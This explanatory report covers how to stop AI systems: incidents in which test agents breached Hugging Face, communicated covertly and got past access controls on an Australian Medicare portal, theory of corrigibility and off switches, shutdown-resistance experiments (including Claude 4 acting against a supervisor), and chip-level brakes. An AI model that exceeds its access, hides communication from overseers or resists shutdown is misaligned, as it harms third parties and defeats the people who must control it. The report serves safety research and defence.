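Stopping a run also leaves what the model has learned intact in its weights. When OpenAI rebuilt the shared server on 6 July, it accidentally erased the agents' message board. But the prototype had trained while a board existed, and by 8 July its agents had created another. OpenAI later found that serious unauthorised communication had become more common over the course of one of the prototype's training runs. If a company resumes from the latest checkpoint, the model keeps any unwanted behaviour it had learned by that point. The company may have to return to an earlier checkpoint and discard the later training, which requires knowing when the behaviour began.

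To keep anyone from running the model in the meantime, the company has to secure every checkpoint, backup and derived model. OpenAI moved the prototype's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the other copies it could find and began changing the encryption keys. This limited the investigation, because METR could not run the prototype to study its behaviour, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. If OpenAI had deleted the weights, no one could have run the prototype later to study it.

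### Safe states and stop categories

Engineers use the term safe state for a condition in which a system can remain without causing harm. A lift is in a safe state when it is stationary with its brakes on. An aircraft has no safe state until it lands, so switching off its engines in flight is not a safe way to stop it.

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop, each of which has a rough equivalent for agents.

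| Category | Machine | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the moving parts goes off at once | Operators end every process immediately |
| 1 | The machine brakes under power, and then the power goes off | Software blocks new tasks, completes or reverses the current action, and then ends the agents |
| 2 | The machine stops under control, but the power stays on | Operators freeze the agents with their memory intact |

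ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, allows only stop categories 0 and 1. It also requires someone to give a separate command to restart the machine after the emergency stop is reset. A company that has stopped its agents could follow the same rule, so that clearing an alarm does not automatically relaunch them.

Cutting the power immediately can itself cause harm. A heavy roller may spin for longer if its brakes lose power too. An agent cut off while moving customer records between two databases might leave some records in both and others in neither. One that is paying invoices might pay some of them twice after a restart. Switching off a computer also erases its working memory, which can hold evidence that exists nowhere else. Very large data centres that stop suddenly can also disrupt the electricity grid. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in Virginia caused data centres to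 drop about 1,500 megawatts of demand at once, and grid operators had to bring the rising voltage back down.

At Hugging Face, the agents had no legitimate work to finish. An agent in the middle of an attack should not get a minute to tidy up, because it could use the time to hide evidence. It would probably have been best to cut network access immediately, freeze the machines, copy their memory and then shut down the agents. If some of a group's work needs an orderly finish, ordinary software should manage it without relying on the agents' cooperation.

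### How long a stop takes

The time needed to stop a system is the sum of four parts:

time to stop = detection + decision + action + confirmation

For the attack on Hugging Face, the clock can start when its server first gave confidential data to an agent.

| Part | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 11 July, 04:38 UTC | OpenAI's alert on 19 July, 12:03 | 8 days 7 hours |
| Decision | 19 July, 12:03 | First runs stopped, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
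| Action | 19 July, 17:37 | Reported shutdown, by 23 July | About 4 days |
| Confirmation | 23 July | Missed version found, 29 July | About 6 days |

The last action in Hugging Face's reconstruction was on 13 July at 14:14 UTC, almost six days before OpenAI's alert. By then, even an instant off switch would have made no difference to Hugging Face. The timing fits iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, in which unnamed sources said OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was over.

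A faster decision would have helped OpenAI itself. The agents read the 956 secrets 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert, and gained full control of one of the underlying machines about an hour later. At 17:34, three minutes before responders began stopping the runs, an agent solved its assigned task.

OpenAI had also received earlier warnings, so detection was not the whole problem, although the table makes it look that way. In late May, an internal team saw agents posting messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were doing the same, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed the shared server, responders took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. The leaders handling that response did not know about the message board or understand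 its importance, and testing resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as both missing the signs and failing to act on them. Measured from 27 June, the decision to stop took 22 days. Ending the June run would not have been enough, because the attack came from agents launched in July. OpenAI would also have had to delay new tests until it understood what had gone wrong.

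OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) claims that the company's current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI had such monitors at the time but did not run them on these tests. The estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors for this kind of behaviour after studying the incident. Still, a day's warning would have been enough even for a decision that took five and a half hours.

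OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That allows up to an hour between detection and a pause. The agents averaged about 160 actions an hour, based on Hugging Face's reconstruction. On 11 July, they shared Hugging Face's credentials on the message board 26 minutes after first obtaining confidential data. An hour's delay would have been too long to prevent that, but short enough to stop them from running their own commands, which they didn't manage for another 11 hours.

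Responders also need to know what to pause. They connected the alert of 19 July to ExploitGym only later, so under a 30-minute rule they might not have known what to stop. OpenAI is building tools that can halt tests across the company by type of agent or task, and a system that ends a test if nobody responds to an alert. It eventually wants to make shutdown in severe cases possible without a human decision.

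### The Medicare portal

OpenAI took much longer to discover another break-in. In June 2026, one of its agents was researching Australian health spending for an internal evaluation when it encountered access controls on a statistics website for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*, the agent worked around the controls, opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

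Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the breach at the time. OpenAI discovered it in August, during a review of past agent activity prompted partly by the Hugging Face incident. It notified Australia on 10 September, at least 72 days after the breach and between 10 and 40 days after discovering it. The agency that runs Medicare took five more days to tell the national cybersecurity centre. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay and wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

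The agent had probably finished its task long before August, so OpenAI may have had nothing left to switch off. But the agent had written files to someone else's server, and the owner could not look for them without knowing about the breach. A complete stop therefore includes telling the people affected. Both delays come from cases that someone eventually discovered, so they are weak evidence of how long other breaches might go unnoticed.

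### When people depend on a model

OpenAI could shut down its prototype without disrupting its products because only a few of its staff used it. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, but it was a commercial product, and customers kept using it. OpenAI argues that the version it sells has safeguards the test version lacked. Even METR's investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts for evidence of what the agents had done.

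When a company switches off a widely used model, any software that requests that model by name stops working unless someone has arranged a substitute. Agents may leave tasks unfinished. Security can also suffer, because companies use models to sort alerts and monitor other models. At a company like Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code, engineers might lose the tool they need to repair the fault.

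The usual fallback is an older model. The company must still have that model's weights, keep enough chips available to run it, and keep its safeguards up to date. Customers have to check that their instructions and software work with it, as it may format answers differently or accept less text at a time. They may also need more staff. Suppose a firm has 1,000 tasks a day for a model, and the new model fails at 10% of them while the old one fails at 30%. The firm's staff would have to handle 300 failures a day instead of 100. The firm could give the old model fewer tasks, but it would have to decide in advance which ones could wait.

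Users can object to a model's removal even when a newer one is available. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days because so many people had complained.

An older model from the same family may also share the fault that led to the shutdown. A model from another company reduces that risk but takes more preparation. Hugging Face had to switch to GLM 5.2 during an emergency. It ran the model on its own machines and finished an analysis in hours that would normally have taken days. It advises other companies to choose and check a fallback model before they need one.

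## Whether an AI system accepts being shut down

A shutdown becomes much harder if the system works against it, and a system can have reason to do so without fearing death. Suppose an agent's only goal is to sort files, it has time to sort 100, and there is a 20% chance that someone will switch it off before it starts. If it leaves the switch alone, it will sort 80 files on average. If it first disables the switch, which takes as long as sorting one file, it will sort 99. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the same point with a robot sent to get coffee, which has a reason to avoid being switched off because it couldn't then fetch the coffee.

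An agent has the same reason to avoid being shut down whether it is sorting files or looking for a cure for cancer. Researchers therefore call self-preservation an instrumentally convergent goal, meaning that it is useful for achieving many different ends. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the term "corrigible" for a system that cooperates with correction anyway. Such a system lets people alter it or switch it off, preferably helping them, and does not deceive or manipulate them. It repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them, and any new systems it builds are also corrigible.

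Philosophers disagree about how widely the argument that AI systems would resist shutdown applies. Alexander Turner and colleagues showed in 2021 that in many simplified environments, avoiding shutdown is best for most of the goals an agent could have. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that a result about most possible goals reveals little about how a particular agent will behave. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, adds that an agent can have several goals at once. If one of them is to respect people's wishes, disabling the off switch damages that goal even if it helps with another, so the agent's choice depends on how much weight each goal has.

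Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar make a related argument about situations that an agent never met in training. They assume that the agent is equally likely to have learned any set of goals that fits its training. For each set that favours shutdown in a new situation, they can construct many others that favour staying on, so the agent is unlikely to choose shutdown. Thorstad rejects the assumption because current models carry lessons over to new cases. A model that has learned to honour shutdown requests in familiar situations will probably honour them in similar ones. These objections count against the claim that resistance is inevitable, but they give less reason to expect that an agent whose instructions mention only its task will accept shutdown.

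### The off-switch game

A request to stop also carries information, since the person making it may have noticed something the machine missed. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this idea with two players, a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action but doesn't know whether it would be good or bad for the human. It can act immediately without consulting her, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

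Suppose the robot believes the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Switching off is worth 0.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act immediately | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a human who never errs | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is worth 4 more than acting, because the human blocks the action only when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the other choices, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

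If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, blocking good actions lowers the expected value of waiting by 6e, and allowing bad ones lowers it by another 4e, leaving 6 − 10e. Waiting is therefore worth 5 if she errs 10% of the time and 2 if she errs 40% of the time. Acting immediately is also worth 2, so the robot does better by ignoring her when her error rate is above 40%. At 50%, her decisions are no better than chance, and waiting is worth only 1.

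The robot's confidence matters too. If it thought the action had a 90% chance of being good, acting would be worth 8 and waiting 9 − 10e, so it would bypass her if her error rate were above 10%. At 99% confidence the limit is 1%. With these payoffs, a robot that leans towards acting defers only while the human's error rate is below the robot's estimate of its own chance of being wrong. Because the decision depends on the robot's own estimate, a robot that is confident but mistaken will override a person who is right. Overriding is sometimes sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose only passenger is a toddler, where the child should not be given an off switch.

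The result therefore depends on a robot that aims at the human's good, has real doubts about what that is, treats her decision as evidence, and expects her to decide well. Designers can't simply add more doubt, because a robot that is too unsure of what people want is of little use to them. In the model, this loss of usefulness grew as the robot had more actions to choose from. The model also makes the human's decision the robot's only source of information about her wishes. If the robot had another source, it might do better to disable the switch, learn more about her wishes, and then decide for itself.

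Soares and colleagues had already doubted that uncertainty would be enough to make an agent accept shutdown. They imagined an agent whose goal is to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and which is unsure only whether opiates or stimulants produce more of it. The agent would investigate that question but still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

Later work relaxed some of the model's assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of robot beliefs and human error, and calls the patterns in the original paper typically unrealistic. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) covers players who see only part of the situation. Someone supervising a fast agent is normally in this position, and an agent that knows things its supervisor doesn't may assume she decided out of ignorance. Today's language models contain no explicit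 estimate of what an action is worth to the person in charge, so the theorem does not apply to them directly.

### Utility indifference

Another approach is to make shutdown worth exactly as much to the agent as continuing. Soares and colleagues model an agent with one score for doing its normal work and another for shutting down properly after someone presses a button. The agent gains by keeping people away from the button if the shutdown score is too low, and by getting them to press it if the score is too high, perhaps by doing harm to alarm them.

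Stuart Armstrong's technique of utility indifference adds a correction to the shutdown score:

correction = expected work score if nobody presses the button − expected shutdown score if somebody does

Suppose the agent expects a score of 50 from its work and 5 from shutting down. A correction of 45 is added to the shutdown score, so both outcomes are worth 50. If the work goes better and the agent comes to expect 80, the correction rises to 75. Because the two outcomes stay equal, the agent gains nothing by using resources to make someone more or less likely to press the button. Once someone has pressed it, the agent can no longer change the correction, so it still scores higher by shutting down properly than by failing to.

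The main objection is that the agent has no incentive to ensure that its shutdown will work. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes the software for heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines respond to the stop button would take slightly more effort. The agent won't make that effort, however dangerous the machines would be after the agent shut down, because the correction makes up for any loss in its shutdown score. An AI company would have the same problem with agents that launch other agents or leave scripts running. Under the definition in *Human Control* (2023), a system is shut down only if its subagents have stopped as well.

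The correction can also reward an agent for causing its own shutdown when its work goes badly. Suppose the agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5. It could build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected work score without a press would be 10, and the correction would raise the value of a press to 10 as well. The agent builds the arm because it now expects 10 instead of 5. A more capable agent might do something alarming whenever its work went badly, so that people would shut it down. Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might solve the coin problem, but they considered the machinery problem harder.

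### Safely interruptible learning

An agent trained by trial and error can learn to avoid interruptions without knowing what an off switch is. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person switches the robot off and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. These interruptions lower the average reward for going outside to 0.5, less than for sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors even though its owner wanted it to bring in boxes from outside.

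Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary override of the robot's behaviour, and try to prevent it from affecting what the robot learns about its task. Whether this works depends on the learning method. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the value of each action by assuming the robot will choose the best available action next, even if a person has just forced it to do something else. Its estimates end up the same as they would have without interruptions. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the action the robot actually takes next, even if it was forced, so the robot learns to avoid places where people interrupt it. A small change to Sarsa fixes this by using the action the robot would have chosen instead of the forced one.

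The proof requires the robot to explore its surroundings thoroughly, so early in training, pressing the button must sometimes have no effect, which is a drawback in an emergency brake. The chance that the button works then rises gradually towards 100%. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether it could rise faster.

A bigger limitation is that the approach assumes the robot's reward already describes what people want, when people often need to shut a system down because its reward doesn't. It is also unclear whether the approach extends to policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Developers generally use descendants of those methods for reinforcement learning on language models, so a company like OpenAI could not rely on the guarantee there. An agent that behaves as if nobody will ever interrupt it again also has no reason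 to save its work before a stop it knows is coming.

### Incomplete preferences

In 2024, the philosopher Elliott Thornley published a theorem showing that, under six assumptions about rational choice, an agent that prefers carrying on to shutting down will reliably try to prevent a press of the shutdown button, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to cause one. The theorem led to the proposal in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025), which is to remove that preference by training agents that have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is the whole course of events up to the agent's shutdown. Such an agent would rather make $20 in an hour than $10 in an hour, but it has no preference between either of those and making $50 in two hours.

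Having no preference between two things differs from rating them equally. A person who likes tea and coffee equally will choose the tea if it comes with a biscuit, but someone with no preference between two very different careers may still have none after one employer offers an extra $100. Designers who rely on a lack of preference therefore don't need to keep two scores perfectly balanced, whereas those who use utility indifference do. Thornley proves that a lack of preference, together with some other conditions, makes an agent neutral about when it is shut down, so it won't give up anything to hasten or delay shutdown.

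The training method in Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* gives an agent less reward if it keeps choosing trajectories of the same length. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tried it on language models and on simple agents that collect coins on a grid. A grid agent can step on a button that makes the game longer. The researchers measure neutrality by how evenly an agent divides its choices between the possible lengths. With two lengths, an even split scores 1, and a 90–10 split scores 0.47. The grid agents learned to score close to the maximum while collecting nearly as many coins as possible for whichever length they chose. According to the paper's summary, the trained agents were also significantly less likely, in unfamiliar settings, to give something up to influence when shutdown happened.

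Thorstad objects that this makes agents perform worse. Suppose a short game offers one coin and a long one offers 100. An ordinary agent extends the game and collects 100. A neutral agent chooses each length half the time and averages 50.5, and the gap widens as the long game becomes more valuable. Cullen and colleagues measure usefulness by comparing an agent only with the best result for the same game length, and they acknowledge that this differs from the everyday meaning. They hope the loss will be smaller in real use, where the time of shutdown depends partly on chance and an agent can work in the meantime. Much of the loss would then come from cases where an agent could have delayed its shutdown, which a brake has to prevent. But a neutral agent might also neglect harmless and useful ways of staying on, such as renewing the cloud account it runs on.

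### Palisade Research's experiment

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI agents, tested how real models respond to a shutdown. In the 2025 study, which Thorstad describes as the most comprehensive of its kind, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems, and each model had to run a command to get the next problem. Partway through, the model received a message that its next request would start a script to shut it down. The researchers counted it as resisting if it still answered later problems.

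Without an instruction to allow shutdown, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers told the models to comply, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the instructions made clear that shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task. Its rate fell to 2% when the researchers added that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

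Models have resisted shutdown in other settings too. When Anthropic released Claude 4 in May 2025, it published a test in which the model could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 pm. The model acted against the supervisor to get the shutdown cancelled.

### Self-preservation or confusion

Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran its own version of Palisade's experiment and concluded that unclear instructions were the more likely explanation. The models had been told to solve all the problems and to allow shutdown, and they could not do both. The team counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, a stricter measure than Palisade's, so the two sets of rates are not directly comparable.

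| Condition, with Gemini 2.5 Pro | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the task is finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did not resist under any of the last three conditions either. These results are the best evidence against a survival instinct. If such an instinct had caused the resistance, the warning about a replacement should have increased it, and finishing the task should have made no difference.

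The team also tried Palisade's clearer instructions, which worked less well than its own. The exact wording therefore matters a lot, which is itself a problem. Both groups attribute much of the behaviour to a drive to complete the task, and Palisade did not claim to have found a general wish to survive.

The resistance in the file-sorting example also comes from an unfinished task. According to the theoretical argument, an agent will resist a shutdown that would stop it from finishing its task, but not once the task is done. DeepMind's results fit that prediction well. They make the problem look more manageable only if a plain statement of priorities continues to override the drive to finish, in which case a company can put the statement in every agent's instructions. But training on longer and harder tasks may strengthen the habit of removing obstacles, and nobody can list every obstacle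 that an agent should leave alone.

Thorstad argues against inferring much about a future catastrophe from Palisade's figures, because Palisade tested only one task, the task was harmless, and clearer instructions reduced resistance. He also argues that the problem lay mostly with Grok 4. That is true of the runs in which the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown, but without that instruction o3 and GPT-5 resisted most of the time. In ordinary use, customers write many of an agent's instructions, and few think to mention shutdown. The higher rates from the runs without the instruction may therefore be a better guide to how an agent set up in a hurry would behave.

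### Evidence from 2026

Palisade's highest rates come from models released in 2025 and can't be assumed to hold for newer ones such as OpenAI's Astra or Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI's hacking exercises with Astra bear on a closely related question, whether a model respects a limit that gets in the way of its task. In these exercises, as in Palisade's study, a clear instruction removed most but not all of the unwanted behaviour.

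The attack on Hugging Face also looks more like persistence at a task than a wish to survive, because the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer. Customers want persistence in an agent that works unsupervised for hours.

Researchers are also testing shutdown in more varied ways. *ShutdownMod* (2026) presents a way to turn any trajectory (a record of an agent's work) into a shutdown test, which would help address the objection that Palisade relied on a single task. Other studies from 2026 examine whether models judge the replacement of software differently when they are the software being replaced, and whether they act to preserve another model.

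*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) tests whether adjusting a very small model's internal activity can make it accept shutdown more often without changing its answers to unrelated questions. The model chooses between KEEP and STOP in invented shutdown scenarios. The researchers warn that choosing KEEP does not prove that a model has a motive to preserve itself. A model that chooses STOP might still not cooperate in a real emergency, especially if it could tell that it was being tested.

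### Relying on the model's cooperation

Even a low rate of resistance matters when a company runs many agents. In a group of 1,200, about as many as in the July incident, 24 would carry on if 2% resisted shutdown, and 864 would if 72% did. The average rate may also be misleading, because copies of one model share the same training and often the same instructions, so a flaw in either could make nearly all of them resist at once.

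The instruction that shutdown takes priority is very easy to add, so a company has good reason to give it to every agent before anything goes wrong. The company's tests should interrupt agents in the middle of a task, because an agent that stops after finishing gives very little evidence that it would stop partway through. It also has to decide whose shutdown requests its agents should obey, or an outsider could halt them with a forged message.

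None of this replaces a stop that works whether or not the model accepts it. In Palisade's experiment, the shutdown script ran where the model could interfere with it. Operators can instead keep the controls on machines that agents can't access, or in the chips themselves. The agent's compliance then matters much less, though it may already have started programs elsewhere that nobody knows about.

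An agent's cooperation is still useful in routine shutdowns, because it may be able to report which payment is half finished or which scripts it has left running. Operators could ask it to finish safely and report what it started, then end it from outside after a fixed time even if it hasn't responded. During an attack, they would skip the request. They could also record how many agents stop when asked and how many have to be ended by force. If the number ended by force rises after a model update, the company will learn of the change during ordinary work instead of during an emergency.

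## Throttles and off switches built into chips

An agent that takes over a company's machines, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, may be able to disable a stop command that runs on those machines. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, describe such an agent as an insider threat. An agent needs broad permissions to be useful, and it could use the same permissions to change the rules that limit it.

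Some engineers want to build the brake into the chip. A program can't rewrite a chip's circuits after the chip is made, although it might find a flaw in them. A hardware brake would also work against people, such as a thief who can erase the chip's software but has to use its circuits as they are.

### An off switch that obeys signed messages

The obvious design is a chip that shuts down when it receives an "off" command. To prevent forgeries, an authority signs the command with a private key, which is a secret number. The chip checks the signature with a matching public key, which cannot produce signatures. But anyone who wants to keep the chip running can block the command by disconnecting the chip from the internet.

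Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gets around this by reversing the signal. The chip works only while it keeps receiving signed approvals, so silence turns it off. Train drivers have a similar device, a pedal that stops the train if they let go of it. Petrie's version has four steps:

1. A small circuit on the chip, called a security block, generates a random number, and the chip's owner sends it to the authority.
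2. The authority signs an approval for that number and sends it back.
3. The block checks the signature and, if it is valid, adds to a usage allowance. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on.
4. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. When it reaches zero, the block stops doing its share of the chip's work.

The random number prevents the owner from using the same approval twice, because the block asks for a different number each time.

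A single block would be easy to attack, so Petrie proposes putting thousands on each chip, each doing a small but necessary job such as routing data. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the surrounding circuits. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

Attackers with physical access could try to make a block skip its check by disturbing the chip's voltage or firing a laser at it, or they could rewire the circuit with an ion beam. Either method is slow and unreliable when each chip has thousands of blocks. Petrie mainly wants to stop a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 chips or more, and the design looks strong against such a project.

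Tampering before or during manufacture is more dangerous than tampering afterwards because one change can affect every chip in a production run. Petrie suggests taking apart a sample of finished chips to look for changes. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the available defences and finds that none is sufficient alone.

The size estimate may also be too low. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, Ansari (2026) considers 40,000 transistors per block tight once designers add voltage-attack detectors and other protections. If blocks had to be ten times larger, 10,000 of them would take up 5% of an H100, and a chip company would be much less willing to give up that much space.

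### A licence that expires

An expiring licence works on the same principle but can run on existing chips. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) proposes a design in which a regulator issues a small signed file for each chip. The file contains the chip's identity, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the basic ticks that time a chip's work. The chip checks the signature, records the licence number so that nobody can reuse it, and counts down the cycles. At zero, it stops until it gets another licence.

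Petrie's sample licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. Nvidia's A100 runs at up to 1.41 billion cycles a second, so the licence would last about eight days. If a regulator stopped issuing licences and the renewal dates were evenly spread, half the chips would stop within four days and the rest within eight. That is fast enough to halt training across a company or a country, but much too slow for an attack like the one on Hugging Face, where the agents broke in within hours.

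Shorter licences would stop chips sooner, but a brief failure at the regulator could then stop chips that are permitted to run. Current chips also have little secure memory for recording used licences. Petrie estimates that an existing chip might have tens or hundreds of spare bits. With 100 bits and a working life of five years, each licence would have to last at least 18 days. The chip could instead request a fresh approval each time it starts, as the security blocks do.

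*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also considers letting a chip continue at reduced capacity when its licence runs out, instead of stopping completely. Ansari describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which the chip would fall to 1% of its normal performance.

Petrie thought in 2024 that a first version could be ready within a year as an update to firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip. The H100 already rejects firmware that lacks a valid signature, and it can block older versions. But a single faulty release with a valid signature can let owners escape the limit. Nvidia made this kind of mistake in 2021, when it limited how fast one of its gaming chips could mine cryptocurrency and within weeks accidentally published software that removed the limit.

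Owners could also save up licences. A chip with ten unused eight-day licences could keep running for nearly three months after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie proposes making chips prove that they have used their old licences before they get new ones.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls licensing a "controllable pause button" and identifies forged licences as a key risk. Anyone who steals the regulator's private key can forge licences that chips cannot distinguish from real ones. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, so that one stolen key is not enough to forge a licence.

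### A limit on communication between chips

Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. Slowing the connections between chips would leave each one working at full speed but make it hard to combine many of them for training. In another RAND scheme that Ansari describes, a chip could communicate quickly only with a fixed set of approved chips. One proposal, which came out of a US Commerce Department request for comment, would limit connections outside the approved group to less than 1 gigabyte a second.

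Suppose two groups of chips are training a model with 70 billion weights and have to exchange an update for each weight. At two bytes per update, that is 140 gigabytes, which takes 140 seconds at 1 gigabyte a second. If the groups had to do this after every few seconds of calculation, they would spend nearly all their time waiting.

But developers have learned to exchange updates less often. The training run for INTELLECT-1 used computers on several continents and synchronised them once every 38 minutes. On that schedule, a 140-second exchange would take up only about 6% of the time. Startups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights this way, but Ansari considers it unclear whether the method can keep up with frontier models. If it can, the limit will lose most of its value.

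A communication limit also does little to stop a finished model. A model that fits within one approved group can run at full speed, and its agents can still coordinate because text messages need little bandwidth. The limit therefore restricts development, as would the proposed chips that could only run inference. Ansari found no published analysis of what limit would prevent frontier training but still allow large scientific calculations.

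### Slowing a chip's memory

Off switches and most licences leave a chip either running or stopped. Ma and Forzani, of Princeton University, propose slowing the parts of a chip that supply it with data, so that operators could adjust the response to how worried they are.

An AI chip has many cores, which do the calculations. Each core has a small, fast store of data called shared memory. All the cores also use a larger store called the L2 cache, and the main memory, which is even larger but slower. Ma and Forzani tested controls on each of these parts and on the connections between them, and chose four.

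The effect of each control depends on what the model is doing. When a language model reads a prompt, it processes many tokens (words or parts of words) at once and reuses the same data, so it slows down if the cache is too small to hold that data. When it generates text, it produces one token at a time and does little calculation with each piece of data it fetches. It spends much of that time waiting for memory, so longer memory delays slow it down a lot.

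The table shows the loss of speed when each resource falls to one eighth of normal or, for the cache delay, rises to eight times normal. The last column counts the flip-flops (circuits that store one bit) that each control adds.

| Control | What changes | Loss when reading a prompt | Loss when generating text | Flip-flops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 cache size | New data can use only part of the cache | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
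| L2 cache delay | Each request to the cache waits longer | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
| L2 cache bandwidth | The cache sends data less often | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
| Shared memory access | Cores can read fewer sections of it at once | 63% | 17% | None |

An 80% loss of speed makes the work take five times as long. Suppose a model normally takes one second to read a question and nine seconds to write the answer. Shrinking the cache raises the total from 10 seconds to about 14, while lengthening the cache delay raises it to 46. For an agent that reads long files and writes short commands, shrinking the cache could cause the greater slowdown.

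An operator who wants to slow a model whatever it is doing therefore needs at least two controls. As a server handles more requests together, generating text puts demands on the chip more like those of reading a prompt. Somewhere between about 500 and 1,000 requests, the other three controls become more effective than the cache delay. Combining controls often adds less than one would expect, because the first has already created the main bottleneck. But a smaller cache combined with slower main memory slows prompt reading by more than their separate effects would suggest.

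The circuits add little to a chip because they resemble parts that chip designers already use. All four controls together need about 26,000 flip-flops. Even at 30 transistors per flip-flop, that is less than 800,000 transistors, compared with 54 billion on an A100.

Each control changes its setting in one clock cycle, but the model's speed takes longer to settle. When the model is reading a prompt, its speed settles about 5,000 cycles after the deepest cut to shared memory access, or 3.5 microseconds at the A100's clock speed. Settling takes 5,000 to 7,000 cycles, or 3.5 to 5 microseconds, after cuts to cache bandwidth. It takes about 80,000 cycles after the deepest cut to cache size, because old data stays in the cache until new data replaces it. Ma and Forzani convert this to about 50 milliseconds, but at the clock speed they give, it is 57 microseconds.

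Lowering the chip's clock speed or switching off some of its cores would be simpler but would also slow other work on the chip. Ma and Forzani ran six programs unrelated to language models, including graphics and scientific ones. The memory controls slowed these far less than the targeted model, except that limiting shared memory access badly affected one scientific program. Switching off cores slowed nearly everything.

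### What the Princeton results leave open

All the slowdowns come from a simulation of Nvidia's A100, a chip introduced in 2020. Ma and Forzani expect the same pattern on newer chips because those also depend on caches and shared memory, but the exact figures may differ. To estimate the effect on three complete models, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B, they added up the simulated times for the main calculations, and the totals followed the same pattern.

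The simulations covered only inference. Training, like reading a prompt, involves large calculations that reuse data, so some of the controls would probably slow it. But these results aren't enough to estimate by how much, and training across thousands of chips has other bottlenecks.

The paper also leaves it to others to detect dangerous behaviour. The trigger could come from a detector on the chip, which would require better ways of understanding a model's internal activity, or from an outside authority that sends a signed message. Checking the signature would probably take longer than changing the setting, so the microseconds cover only the last part of the response. As with an "off" command, if someone blocks the outside message, the chip stays at full speed. A licence could solve this by letting the chip run at full speed only while its approvals are current.

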